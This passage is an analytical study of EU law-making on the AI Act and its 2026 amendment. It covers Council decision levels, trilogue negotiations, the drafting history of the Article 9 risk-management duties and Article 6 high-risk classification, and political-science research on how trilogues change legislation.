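Ministers may have become more involved as Parliament gained power. Häge (2011), in *Politicising Council Decision-making*, tested this on about 6,000 legislative files completed between 1980 and 2007. Parliament's powers grew in steps over that period, and at any one time they depended on the procedure. Under the consultation procedure, Parliament could only give an opinion. The cooperation procedure, introduced in 1987, made it harder for the Council to overrule Parliament's amendments. Co-decision, introduced in 1993 and strengthened in 1999, eventually gave Parliament powers similar to the Council's.

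Häge's explanation is that officials mainly want to avoid blame. They receive a proposal first, often before their minister has heard of it, and decide whether to refer it to the minister. A powerful Parliament raises new issues, takes more extreme positions and attracts public attention. This makes mistakes more likely and more visible, so officials find it safer to let the minister decide.

The data fit this account. Ministers were more likely to decide a file themselves when the procedure gave Parliament more power, and Häge describes the association as strong and robust.

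Häge's argument may not hold for a law negotiated in trilogue, because it depends on Parliament working in public, where outsiders can see a dispute and put pressure on ministers, and trilogues are closed. Farrell and Héritier had predicted in an earlier article that informal talks would shift influence within the Council to the people conducting them, usually the Presidency and Coreper rather than ministers. Häge accepted that this could weaken the effect he described. His study covers files only up to 2007, so it cannot show which of the two effects was stronger by the time of the AI Act.

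### How the two AI laws would count

The AI Act counts as a ministerial decision if decisions are classified by the highest level that discussed them, because ministers agreed the general approach in December 2022. They may have had little left to settle, since the Presidency had already asked Coreper to endorse the text in November. The general approach could therefore have been what researchers call a "false" B item, which officials have fully agreed but ministers discuss anyway. Häge still counts these items as ministerial, reasoning that ministers at least know what they are approving.

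If we judge by which level discussed it last, Coreper probably decided the AI Act. Coreper authorised the concessions in trilogue during 2023 and took up the final deal on 2 February 2024. France later recalled that the Commission had promised in a declaration at that meeting, among other things, a flexible approach to classifying general-purpose models. On 21 May the telecommunications ministers adopted the law as the first A item on their legislative list. The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agenda* (2024) lists a debate on implementing EU rules, but none on whether to adopt the AI Act. The ministers' vote was unanimous, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024).

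Häge's rule for unclear cases would give a third answer. It is based only on the Coreper meeting just before adoption, where the AI Act appeared on an I/A note, so it would classify the law as decided by a working party. That is hard to defend for a text that had been through months of trilogues. Häge designed the rule for first readings in 2003, when ministers often took a position before Parliament had finished its amendments and left Coreper to deal with them afterwards. The AI Act took much the same path, but far more of the bargaining took place in the stage that Coreper handled.

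Ministers were even less involved in the 2026 amendment. Coreper agreed the negotiating mandate, so ministers had no general approach to adopt. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that Coreper also authorised the Presidency to write to Parliament about the final deal.

Employment and social affairs ministers then adopted the law in Luxembourg. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) list it fourth among the legislative items, between a ban on exporting municipal waste and a decision on the coal and steel research fund. Nothing else on the Council's *Provisional Agenda* (2026) concerned the amendment.

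| | AI Act | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Coreper approves | Part 1, 15 May 2024 | Part 2, 24 June 2026 |
| Ministers adopt | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Ministers responsible for | Transport, telecommunications and energy | Employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs |
| Votes against or abstentions in the minutes | None | None |
| Statements | France, Austria | Belgium, Greece, the Commission |

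It is less certain that ministers never debated the amendment. Telecommunications ministers discussed digital simplification on 5 December 2025, and member states "welcomed the proposal for a digital omnibus", according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025). But the Commission had made two omnibus proposals, one on AI and one on digital law more widely, and the summary does not distinguish between them. In the Council of the EU's *Simplification and digitalisation* (2025), a note for the meeting, the Presidency asked about a general review of digital rules and their enforcement. The note assigned the omnibus to the General Affairs Council.

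The telecommunications ministers next heard about "the digital omnibus" on 9 June 2026, when the Presidency gave them an update under "any other business" (Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026*, 2026). Negotiators had settled the AI amendment a month earlier. If ministers debated its articles anywhere, it was probably in the General Affairs Council. If they did not, the amendment counts as Coreper's decision on both of Häge's measures, unless the general discussion in December is enough to make it a ministerial one.

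No member state voted against the amendment, but some had reservations. Belgium made its support conditional on the new ban on AI systems that generate sexual content without consent. Belgium and Greece regretted the extra time for labelling AI-generated content, and Greece had already objected when the Council was preparing its mandate. The text that ministers adopted also includes two deadlines for the Commission, which was "deeply concerned" about them. One requires it to publish guidelines on how the high-risk requirements fit with product laws by 1 August 2027, a year before those requirements apply to products. The Commission feared that publishing so early would make the guidelines less reliable.

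## Trilogues, technical meetings and the four-column table

Negotiators worked on the wording of the AI Act in five political trilogues and at least 22 technical meetings before ministers adopted the Act as an A item. Politicians and senior officials from Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet in political trilogues, and their staff prepare the text in technical meetings. The Council of the EU's note on Parliament's first reading calls these meetings "informal contacts".

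Staff negotiated some of the AI Act's central safety wording. In the article on risk management, they agreed which risks a provider must look for and which it may leave aside. Politicians later confirmed most of that wording, together with many other articles.

### Who attends

The rapporteur leads the negotiations for Parliament, and the chair or a vice-chair of the lead committee presides over Parliament's team. Each political group can also send its shadow rapporteur. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, because the internal market and civil liberties committees shared the file.

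Only the Presidency negotiates for the Council, with help from the Council's secretariat and legal service. The other 26 governments do not attend. An ambassador or deputy ambassador usually speaks for the Presidency, though a minister or state secretary may take over for the last round. The Commission sends a senior official or a commissioner, along with some of the officials who drafted the proposal.

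Politicians rarely attend technical meetings. The Presidency's specialists on the file meet the staff of the parliamentary committee, advisers to the political groups, the members' assistants and the Commission's drafting team. Officials from the Council's secretariat also attend, and lawyers from the three institutions may join.

The Council controls its negotiator, the Presidency, by requiring it to go back to Coreper before making a new concession. Parliament exercises more of its control during the trilogue itself, where shadow rapporteurs can object immediately. Its Rules of Procedure also give the negotiating team at least 48 hours to read any document for a trilogue, or 24 hours in urgent cases, and require the chair and rapporteur to report back to the committee afterwards. In technical meetings, however, shadow rapporteurs usually depend on their advisers to notice problems.

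### The AI Act's five trilogues

The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after Parliament's vote. Each institution set out its priorities, and the negotiators gave their staff "a broad mandate to work on the entire proposal". The counts of technical meetings below come from the Presidency's notes of July, September, October and November 2023.

| Political trilogue | Technical meetings since the previous one | What the negotiators settled |
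|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | None | The mandate for staff |
| 18 July | 2 | Some less controversial parts and most of the chapter on innovation |
| 2–3 October | 10 | More of the less controversial parts |
| 24 October | 4 | How to classify high-risk AI systems |
| 6–8 December | 6 | All remaining political issues |

The total of 22 is a minimum because each note appeared some days before the trilogue it was written for. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and Council negotiators hold more technical meetings* (2023) lists nine dates between 7 November and 4 December, four of them after the last note. If those four meetings went ahead, the total rises to 26.

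For the two-day October trilogue in Strasbourg, staff had prepared more than 30 articles and an annex for confirmation. The politicians also had the three disputed topics on their agenda, so they can hardly have debated each prepared article in detail.

On foundation models and prohibitions, staff were waiting for political direction before drafting any articles. On 13 November, Table.Media reported that negotiators had broken off a technical trilogue because Parliament and the Council were so far apart on foundation models.

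The fifth trilogue combined technical and political talks. By Friday 8 December, the negotiators had been talking for 32 hours, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. They spent that day alternating between technical meetings and separate rooms, where each side examined the latest proposals.

Negotiations on the 2026 amendment followed the same method but moved faster. The first trilogue again gave staff a broad mandate for the whole proposal. They agreed on most of it between 26 March and 17 April 2026, in technical meetings that the Council of the EU describes as "numerous".

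### How the table works

The negotiators work from a table with four columns, which contain, from left to right, the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement. Each row covers one paragraph or point of the law and keeps the same number from version to version. Bold italics mark words added to the Commission's proposal, and strikethrough marks deletions. By January 2024 the table ran to 892 pages, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024), compared with 258 pages for the consolidated law.

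The Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023 marks rows green if staff have agreed them, yellow if they still await Parliament's final checks, and red if they depend on a decision about a larger political issue, such as prohibitions or foundation models. Square brackets mark a few words within a row that also depend on such a decision.

Article 9, on risk management, had 20 rows in that table, including its title. Staff had marked 13 of them green, six yellow and one red. The red row concerned real-world testing, which depended on another article that the politicians had not yet agreed on.

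The colours show how far the talks had got, but not whose wording prevailed. Finding that out requires comparing the columns, because the "Text Origin" label under many draft texts is unreliable. For example, one sentence in Article 9 matches the Council's mandate word for word but is labelled "Auxiliary 1".

The table that Coreper received in November had a fifth column, headed "Presidency", for compromise proposals. Some of the table's cells also contained working comments. For example, Parliament wanted the instructions for a high-risk AI system to be available in the language of the country where it is used. The comment in the draft column was "parked, possible Deletion", and the entry in the Presidency's column was "Deletion". The requirement is not in the version of that article that Coreper received in January.

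### How Article 9 changed

The first step in the risk-management process is to identify risks, and the three institutions' drafts differed on whether providers had to look for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" at this step. For example, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review can foresee that some employers will reject everyone near the bottom without reading the applications, even if the instructions forbid it.

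| Text | Risks to identify | Protected interests | Foreseeable misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Known and foreseeable | Not listed | Covered in a second step |
| Council, 2022 | Known and foreseeable, and "most likely to occur" | Health, safety, fundamental rights | In neither step |
| Parliament, 2023 | Known and reasonably foreseeable | The same three, plus democracy, the rule of law and the environment | Covered in the first step |
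| Draft, September 2023 | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Parliament's list, in brackets | Covered in the first step |
| Draft, November 2023 | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Health, safety, fundamental rights, in brackets | Covered in a second step |
| Final law | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Covered in a second step |

The September draft mostly followed Parliament. Staff restored the reference to misuse and dropped the phrase "most likely to occur", which might have allowed providers to ignore rare but serious harms. They put Parliament's longer list of interests in brackets, and the row was marked yellow.

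By 24 November the row was green, but staff had removed misuse from it and instead restored the Commission's second step, in which providers estimate and evaluate the risks from both intended use and misuse. Parliament and the Council had both deleted that step from their texts, and staff had marked the deletion green in September.

The November change affects what providers have to do about misuse. Both the September draft and the final law require measures against the risks identified in the first step, but that step included misuse in the draft and covers only intended use in the final law. Read literally, the list of steps requires the provider of the hiring system to evaluate the risk that employers will misuse it, but not to take measures against that risk. A later paragraph supports a broader reading, since it requires providers to reduce, as far as technically feasible, risks "identified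 and evaluated" under any of the steps. The separate article on human oversight also covers misuse. The change therefore weakened the September draft, although it is hard to say by how much.

Negotiators settled the bracketed text on protected interests in the Council's favour. In its note of 26 January 2024, the Council of the EU explains that the statement of purpose in Article 1 mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, but that later references to risk cover only health, safety and fundamental rights, "in line with the Council's mandate". The wording Parliament secured in Article 1 is therefore missing from the article on which risks providers must look for.

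The final text also kept the Council's proposal to limit the duty to risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Neither the Commission nor Parliament had proposed this limit. Staff marked the sentence green in September and left it unchanged in November, and it is now Article 9(3). It weakens the duty compared with the Commission's and Parliament's texts, because providers have fewer risks to manage. A risk that a provider could avoid only by keeping the system off the market may fall outside the duty.

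Parliament also softened the article. The Commission and the Council both wanted providers to design out risks "as far as possible". Parliament changed this to "as far as technically feasible" and asked providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The September draft and the final law both kept Parliament's arguably weaker standard but dropped the clause on experts and stakeholders.

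The text in a green row could still change. All three institutions wanted providers to tell users about residual risks, the ones that remain after the provider has taken its measures. The September draft included this duty in a green row. By November the duty had disappeared, although the row was still green, and it is not in the final law.

That deletion dilutes the text compared with the Commission's proposal and both mandates. The notes don't include a reason for it. Staff may have thought the duty was redundant, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, including misuse. But a provider no longer has to tell users which risks it has judged acceptable. In the same row, staff also changed "reasonably acceptable" to "acceptable", which makes the test for residual risks slightly stricter.

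Staff probably made these later changes. According to the Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023, the politicians had provisionally agreed Articles 8 to 12 at the second and third trilogues, with some rows still subject to checks. The Presidency then listed 12 topics for the politicians to settle in December. Only one, real-world testing, was directly about Article 9. The new wording on misuse and residual risks was among the green text that the Presidency asked Coreper to confirm before the last trilogue.

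The notes do not show how closely the politicians supervised this work. A rapporteur may have approved each change by phone, and the Presidency consulted the working party before the third, fourth and fifth trilogues. Staff also worked from mandates that ministers and Parliament had adopted, but none of those mandates included a proposal to remove the duty to tell users about residual risks.

### What researchers have found about trilogues

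The table records what changed between two dates but not who suggested the change, so researchers have to interview or observe the participants to find out. Laloux's *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations* draws on several such accounts and cites two of them, Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood (2015) and Brandsma and colleagues (2021), for the finding that trilogues have become routine. The first trilogues were highly informal, but Parliament and the Council have since adopted internal rules for them. Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood describe the result as "an elaborate and ritualized process" involving a wide range of people.

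The AI Act's records fit that description, since the Spanish Presidency in 2023 and the Cypriot Presidency in 2026 prepared their trilogues in much the same way. But official notes would probably look orderly even if the meetings were chaotic, because a Presidency writes them to get approval. Interviews are better evidence of how people behave in the meetings, though participants may exaggerate their own part in a deal.

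Researchers disagree about how much influence the Commission has in trilogues. Its main task there is to help Parliament and the Council find a compromise. It claimed this role as early as 1981, when it wrote in a communication quoted by Rugge that it would have to "make every effort to foster political understanding between the three institutions".

Some of the researchers Laloux reviews think this role gives the Commission an advantage. Commission officials who suggest compromises can favour those that keep the Commission's text largely intact. The Commission also knows the subject well from preparing the proposal, and it can threaten to withdraw the proposal if amendments would distort its purpose. This threat is strongest early in the procedure, when most trilogues now take place.

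Others think trilogues have weakened the Commission. Parliament and the Council now talk directly, so they need a mediator less and can more easily agree on changes that the Commission dislikes. Fuglsang and Olsen (2009) argued that the Commission's representatives lacked the political skills to negotiate effectively in such meetings. Laloux's own statistical analysis found no sign that trilogues had made it harder for the Commission to defend its proposals.

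The AI Act negotiations twice restored Commission wording that legislators had deleted. One example is the second risk-management step, which both Parliament and the Council had removed. The other is the Commission's power to review emergency permissions to use a high-risk AI system before it has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law's requirements. The Council had deleted this power in its general approach, and in November the Presidency suggested restoring it. Parliament wanted a judge to authorise these permissions when the reason was public security, but the Council refused. The final deal included the Commission's review power but did not require a judge's authorisation.

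Both outcomes suited the Commission, and the second gave it a supervisory role, but they are weak evidence of skilful brokering. The Commission's proposal is in the first column of every row, and negotiators who cannot accept each other's wording may find it easiest to return to that text. The notes do not record who proposed restoring the second risk-management step.

### Drafting after the political deal

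Negotiators announced their deal on 9 December 2023, before the text was finished. Cunningham reports in *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line* that France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse the deal in Coreper before the winter break because they had not seen the final wording. They also had reservations about the compromise itself. Belgium took over the Presidency on 1 January and organised more technical meetings to produce a complete law by the end of the month.

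According to the Council of the EU, the January work was meant to bring the recitals into line with the agreed articles. Recitals impose no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Negotiators can also use them for wording that one side wants and the other will not accept as a rule. For example, Parliament wanted the instructions for high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, examples of their limitations and of situations in which they should not be used. The comment beside this wording in the November table is "go to recital", and the examples are now in Recital 72. This weakens Parliament's text, because providers can leave out the examples without breaching Article 13.

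On 26 January the Presidency sent the text to Coreper and asked for permission to send Parliament a letter promising that the Council would approve the law if Parliament adopted exactly this text, "subject to revision by the lawyer linguists". Lawyer linguists check that a law is consistent and means the same in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Coreper agreed on 2 February. France and Germany had recently argued for looser requirements in some areas, but there had been few last-minute changes, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

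The version of the AI Act that Parliament approved on 13 March had not been translated or legally checked, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024). Parliament therefore published a corrigendum, a list of corrections, on 16 April. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that it dealt with errors of language, numbering and cross-references. Members could have objected on 24 April, but none did, and the corrected version became Parliament's position without another vote on the substance.

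Most of this revision was routine. Comparing the January text with the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online version of the article in force, shows two edits that may have legal consequences. (The 2026 amendment left Article 9 unchanged.)

In January, the Council's limit applied to "the risks referred to in this paragraph", but the final law has "in this Article". Read literally, the limit now also covers the later paragraph on residual risks, so a provider could leave out a risk it cannot reasonably reduce when it makes the final judgement of whether the system is acceptable. The lawyers may only have meant to repair a broken reference, because the limit was in a paragraph of its own that mentioned no other risks. The change probably makes little practical difference, since residual risks are mostly what remains of the risks the provider has already identified.

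The other edit removed a leftover phrase. The Commission had wanted providers to inform users "in particular" about the risks covered by the second step, which include those from misuse. Staff cut most of that passage during the talks, but the January text still contained a reference to the second step that no longer made grammatical sense. The final law drops the reference and requires the information that Article 13 prescribes.

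Corrections to the AI Act continued after it was published. The Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), another corrigendum, is dated 17 April 2026. The Presidency asked Coreper for a revised mandate to amend the Act on the same day.

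## How much trilogues change a law

The AI Act's negotiators changed Article 9 several times during the trilogues, but one article can't show how much trilogues usually change a law. Political scientists have studied this question across hundreds of EU laws, mostly by using software to compare successive versions of each text. They found that negotiators write only a small part of the average law in trilogues, but move further from their mandates than a halfway compromise would require.

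### Where a law's words come from

In *The origins of EU legislation*, Laloux and Delreux (2021) traced the words of 219 laws from 2012–2018 back to the phase in which each word first appeared. Most of the words came from the Commission's proposal, and trilogues added little new content.

*Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, an earlier conference draft by Laloux and Delreux, gives figures for this. It covers 278 laws from the same years, so the shares in the published article may differ somewhat.

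| Where the word first appears | Average share of the final law |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 62% |
| Both Parliament's and the Council's positions | 24% |
| Parliament's position only | 6% |
| Council's position only | 3% |
| None of these, so added in trilogue | 4% |

The software first removes punctuation, capitalization and very common words such as "the", and reduces the remaining words to their stems. It then removes from the final law every word that is also in the Commission's proposal, and then every word that is in the positions Parliament and the Council held before the first trilogue. The negotiators must have added the words that remain.

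Take an invented clause on how often a provider must test its system:

| Text | Clause |
|---|---|
| Commission | Providers must test the system every 12 months. |
| Parliament | Providers must test the system every 6 months and publish the results. |
| Council | Providers must test the system every 24 months. |
| Final law | Providers must test the system every 18 months and publish a summary. |

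Removing the common words from the final clause leaves seven: "provider", "test", "system", "18", "month", "publish" and "summary". Four of these are in the Commission's proposal, which therefore accounts for 57% of the clause. "Publish" is only in Parliament's version, which accounts for 14%. The trilogue accounts for the remaining 29%, with "18" and "summary".

These percentages don't measure how demanding the clause is. If the negotiators had settled on 24 months, providers would test their systems a quarter as often as Parliament wanted. The software would attribute that number to the Council, even though the negotiators chose it over Parliament's in the trilogue. If they had dropped the duty to publish, the software would have recorded nothing, because it counts only words in the final law.

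Laloux and Delreux's measure also reflects the length of a change more than its legal effect. It includes the recitals, which impose no duties of their own. In a law of 10,000 counted words, changing "12 months" to "24 months" affects one word, or 0.01% of the text, while a new page of recitals with 250 counted words makes up 2.5%. Yet a single number can help decide which companies a duty covers, as the AI Act's computing threshold does.

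The method could miss much of what trilogues changed in Article 9. The software would attribute the restored step on misuse to the Commission and the limit on which risks providers must manage to the Council. It would not count the deleted duty to tell users about residual risks, because a deletion leaves no words in the final text. All three changes affect what a provider has to do, but they would add almost nothing to the trilogue's share.

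This weakens Laloux and Delreux's conclusion in the conference draft that concerns about the secrecy of trilogues need some nuance. They reason that negotiators mostly combine positions each institution had already adopted. That is a fair reply to the claim that trilogues produce laws from scratch, but critics can still object that the public can't see why negotiators kept one institution's wording and dropped the other's.

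### When the proposal matters less

Laloux and Delreux found that less of the final law came from the Commission's proposal when the institutions disagreed more, which they measured by how much the three institutions' opening texts differed. This is partly to be expected, since legislators who rewrite more of a proposal keep less of it. The finding also suggests that the average is a poor guide to a contested law such as the AI Act, whose chapter on general-purpose models was not in the proposal.

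The draft also shows large differences between policy areas. The Commission's proposal supplied 81% of the words in laws handled by Parliament's regional development committee, but 53% in those handled by its employment committee. Employment laws also had the largest share of wording introduced in trilogues, at 9%. Directives, which each country has to write into national law, kept less of the Commission's text than other laws.

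Timing also mattered. Deals struck near the end of a Council Presidency contained less of the Commission's wording, perhaps because Presidencies try to close their hardest files before they hand over. Laloux and Delreux had expected the opposite, because they thought negotiators in a hurry would fall back on the Commission's wording. The AI Act deal came about three weeks before the end of Spain's Presidency.

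### How far negotiators move from their mandates

Laloux and Delreux (2018), in *How much do agents in trilogues deviate from their principals’ instructions?*, used a different measure, which does register deletions. Their "deviation index" starts with the number of edits needed to turn a negotiator's mandate into the final deal. An edit is a word that someone has inserted, deleted, replaced or moved. Some movement is unavoidable, so they subtract half the number of edits that separate the two mandates, as if each side had gone halfway. They then divide by the length of the mandate:

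Deviation = (edits from own mandate to deal − ½ × edits between the two mandates) ÷ words in own mandate

Suppose Parliament's mandate has 1,000 words, the deal is 500 edits away from it, and the two mandates are 400 edits apart. Half the distance between the mandates is 200 edits, so the rapporteur's score is (500 − 200) ÷ 1,000, or 0.3. A score of zero would mean the rapporteur had gone exactly halfway.

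Laloux and Delreux calculated scores for both negotiators on 111 laws agreed at first reading between December 2012 and 2016. The average was 0.303, and only 10 of the 222 scores were zero or lower. Rapporteurs averaged 0.4 and Presidencies 0.21, so Parliament's negotiators moved about twice as far beyond the halfway point as the Council's.

One explanation is that the Council usually adopts its mandate after Parliament and can give its negotiator more precise instructions. That would not apply to the AI Act, where the Council went first. Another explanation is that a deal is easier to block in the Council, where a minority of governments can stop it. Laloux and Delreux also suggest that the rapporteur may be freer to concede when other political groups are in the room, because the rapporteur can check immediately whether a concession still has a majority.

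They found no sign that negotiators moved further when their institution had backed the mandate more strongly. It also did not seem to matter whether the Presidency came from a large country or the rapporteur from a large political group.

Trilogues add only 4% of a law's words, yet negotiators end up far from their mandates. Both can be true because a deal can move away from a mandate without gaining new words, for example when a rapporteur gives up 50 of Parliament's amendments.

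The index uses the mandate from before the first trilogue, so it also counts concessions that the institution later approved. A negotiator can therefore score high without disobeying instructions. Coreper revised the AI Act mandate twice in 2023, and any concession it authorised would still raise the Presidency's score.

### Influence from running the talks

Farrell and Héritier predicted that trilogues would empower the people who conduct them. This is hard to test with an index, which measures how far a negotiator moved but not whether the negotiator wanted to move. In *He who controls the process controls the outcome?*, Brandsma and Hoppe looked for evidence of intent in three railway laws that the EU agreed in 2016, using documents and interviews with seven people involved in the talks.

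In one of these laws, on public contracts for train services, Parliament wanted a binding rule requiring new operators to take over the previous operator's staff on similar or better terms. A new rapporteur, Wim van de Camp, inherited this position after the 2014 elections but disagreed with it, as did van de Camp's party group. Van de Camp worked with the Presidency and the Commission to keep the rule out of the law. They planned their arguments before each trilogue and invited the Socialist shadow rapporteur to negotiate the issue in person. Sharing responsibility for the result made it harder for the Socialists to vote against the deal. The final law did not include the binding rule.

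The deviation index fits this account, with a score of 0.62 for van de Camp and −0.08 for the Presidency. Laloux and Delreux had checked their scores against an earlier version of the case study. Van de Camp's score would have been the same if he had fought for the staff rule and lost.

The other two rapporteurs had less success. One secured a special article on high-speed rail, but the Council won almost everything else. The other agreed with the Presidency to stop talking to German representatives, who wanted a later deadline. Germany still got the later deadline because the negotiators needed its support on another file.

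Brandsma and Hoppe chose these laws because the rapporteurs should have had little freedom. The talks took place at second reading, under tight deadlines, and the rapporteurs had inherited mandates they had not drafted. If rapporteurs could steer the process even there, they can probably do so elsewhere. But three linked laws cannot show how often rapporteurs steer the process, and several earlier statistical studies found no general effect of rapporteurs doing so.

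### The Commission's hold on its proposal

Earlier studies differed on whether Parliament and the Council rewrite more of a proposal in trilogues. Cross and Hermansson found in 2017 that they did, while Kreppel found no robust effect in 2018.

Laloux traced much of the disagreement to laws that needed no negotiation. These made up 19% of a sample of 1,192 laws from 1999 to 2016, and they barely changed from the Commission's proposal. When Laloux grouped them with laws negotiated through the formal readings, a given word of the proposal seemed about 12 percentage points more likely to change in trilogue laws than in that group. When Laloux counted the uncontested laws separately, a word was about 4 points less likely to change in trilogue laws than in laws settled at a formal second reading.

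The result could mean that the Commission kept its influence when trilogues took over, or that it never had much influence after publishing a proposal. Laloux leaves both possibilities open.

Laloux and Panning (2021), in *Why Defend Something I Don’t Agree with?*, tested whether disputes inside the Commission make its proposals easier to change, since a commissioner who lost an internal argument might not defend the result very hard in a trilogue. They counted the edits between proposal and final law for 216 laws agreed at first reading between 2012 and 2019. As signs of conflict, they used the number of Commission departments involved and whether the commissioners had needed to debate the proposal. They also checked whether a previous set of commissioners had issued the proposal and how close the current ones were to the end of their term.

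At first, most of these factors seemed to matter. Once Laloux and Panning accounted for how far Parliament's and the Council's mandates were from the proposal, only the number of departments remained significant at the usual 5% level. Its effect was small, roughly 1% more change for each extra department. The distance between the proposal and the two mandates was a much better predictor of how much a law would change. Internal disputes therefore seem to matter mainly earlier, by making it harder for the Commission to propose something the legislators will accept.

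### National leaders and the speed of a law

The European Council, the summit of national leaders, has no legislative role, but its conclusions often name particular proposals and ask for quick agreement. *In the shadow of the European Council*, by Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, tested whether this speeds up adoption, using 2,139 laws and pending proposals from July 1999 to August 2024. Leaders had named 305 of them at least once. The study treated a proposal as a priority for a year after each mention. The average time to adoption was 639 days.

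Early in the procedure, laws that EU leaders named as priorities tended to be adopted faster. This link began to fade after about a year and a half, and laws named after about 30 months were, if anything, adopted more slowly, perhaps because leaders tend to name old files that are already stuck. The overall result is also somewhat fragile. In the simplest model, priority laws were adopted more slowly, and they were adopted faster only once Bressanelli and colleagues allowed for factors such as a law's complexity. The link was clearer after 2009, when the European Council became a formal EU institution. Laws that responded to a crisis also passed faster, but leaders' priorities did not explain why.

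The AI Act had been proposed 30 months before the trilogue of 24 October 2023, so on these estimates a push from national leaders would have come too late to speed it up. The 2026 amendment took just over seven months from proposal to adoption, well within the period when priorities seem to matter. The study measures only speed, and a faster law could be stricter, weaker or much the same.

### Applying this research to the AI Act

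No one appears to have published a text analysis of this kind for the AI Act. The samples used to study wording end in 2019 or earlier, before the Commission proposed the Act. A related dataset tracks changes to 529 proposals on justice and home affairs, but it stops in 2017. Tacea describes it in the journal issue introduced by Ripoll Servent and Tacea (2021) in *Resilient Institutions*.

A researcher could run the word count on the AI Act now, because the proposal, both opening positions and the final law are public. The count would show how much of the wording was new, but the researcher would still have to read the articles side by side to find out whether the requirements became stricter. Even that would not show who had influence. Ripoll Servent and Tacea point out that amendments don't record informal bargaining and may reflect what an institution asked for as a tactic rather than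 what it wanted.

Estimating what an open process would have produced is even harder. Laloux could compare trilogues with the formal readings because many older laws had gone through those readings. The same comparison is not possible for laws agreed between 2019 and 2024, because none went beyond an early second reading. Formal readings are also an imperfect stand-in for open negotiation, because the Council's working parties and Coreper meet in private under either procedure.

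## Risk classification in the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Most of the AI Act's technical requirements apply only to AI systems classified as "high-risk". A small change to Article 6, which sets the classification rules, can therefore matter more than a large change to any single requirement.

In 2021 the Commission proposed classifying every system with a listed use as high-risk. Neither the Council nor Parliament accepted this. The final law lets providers exempt their own systems that meet one of four conditions, unless the system profiles people.

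### Two ways to be high-risk

Article 6(1) covers products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. The institutions barely disagreed about this before 2024. Parliament wanted to count only outside checks "related to risks for health and safety", but negotiators had dropped that phrase by November 2023. (The 2026 amendment later changed the rules on safety components and product laws.)

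Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services;
- law enforcement;
- migration;
- justice and democratic processes.

The main dispute was whether a listed use should be enough to make a system high-risk.

### Three opening positions

Under the Commission's proposal, any AI system with a listed use was high-risk. Legislators would judge the risk once, when they wrote the list, and a provider would only have to compare its system's intended purpose with the entries. This was simple, but some entries were broad. The entry on hiring covered AI for "recruitment or selection of natural persons", including screening applications.

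The Council kept this default but exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. Its examples were document management and translation for information. It added in a recital that profiling should not "typically" count as accessory. Providers would apply the exemption themselves, and the Council's Article 6 did not require them to record their reasons or tell an authority. The Commission would have a year after the law entered into force to adopt binding rules on what "purely accessory" meant.

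Parliament proposed that a system with a listed use should no longer be high-risk by default, but only if it posed a "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, or, for critical infrastructure, to the environment. Providers would have to weigh how severe, intense, likely and lasting the harm could be, and whom it could affect.

A provider that thought its system fell below this threshold would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. If the provider meant to offer the system in several countries, the notice would go to the AI Office, a central EU body. A one-page summary could be enough. The provider could start selling immediately, but if it launched before the three months were up and had misclassified the system, it would risk a fine.

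Parliament's test was therefore vaguer than the Council's, but an authority would at least have heard about every exemption.

### The September 2023 draft

By September 2023, the negotiators had a combined draft, which the Presidency described to Coreper as a "rule-exception approach" in the Council of the EU's note of 25 September. Systems with a listed use would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt its system if it met one of three conditions:

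- it performed a narrow procedural task of low complexity;
- it confirmed or improved a minor factor in a human assessment without replacing that assessment;
- it performed a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiled people would always be high-risk. The Council's recital had said only that this would typically be so.

Providers claiming the exemption would have to document their reasoning before launch and show it to an authority on request. They would also have to register the system in an EU database, stating which condition they relied on and briefly explaining why. The Presidency told Coreper that authorities could carry out "random checks". Under the draft article, an authority with "sufficient reasons" to suspect a misclassification would have to evaluate the system and, if necessary, order the provider to comply.

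The draft was stricter than the Council's text, which required no such paperwork. It left out the notice to the authority and the three-month review in Parliament's text, so an authority might look at a doubtful claim only after the system was in use.

According to the same note, the remaining disagreement was over Parliament's request to change the three conditions to give providers "more flexibility" in classifying their systems. The Presidency asked the member states whether they could accept this. Parliament's request does not fit the usual account of a strict Parliament and a lax Council.

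The evidence for this is limited, because the note is the Presidency's summary of Parliament's position and does not quote the wording Parliament wanted. "Parliament" here means its negotiators, since the plenary never voted on looser conditions. But the request is consistent with the plenary's position, an open test of significant risk, which gives a provider more room to argue than three fixed conditions do.

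### The October negotiations

Coreper gave the Presidency "some flexibilities" on classification, according to the Council of the EU's note of 17 October, but the trilogue of 2 and 3 October did not settle the mechanism or the list.

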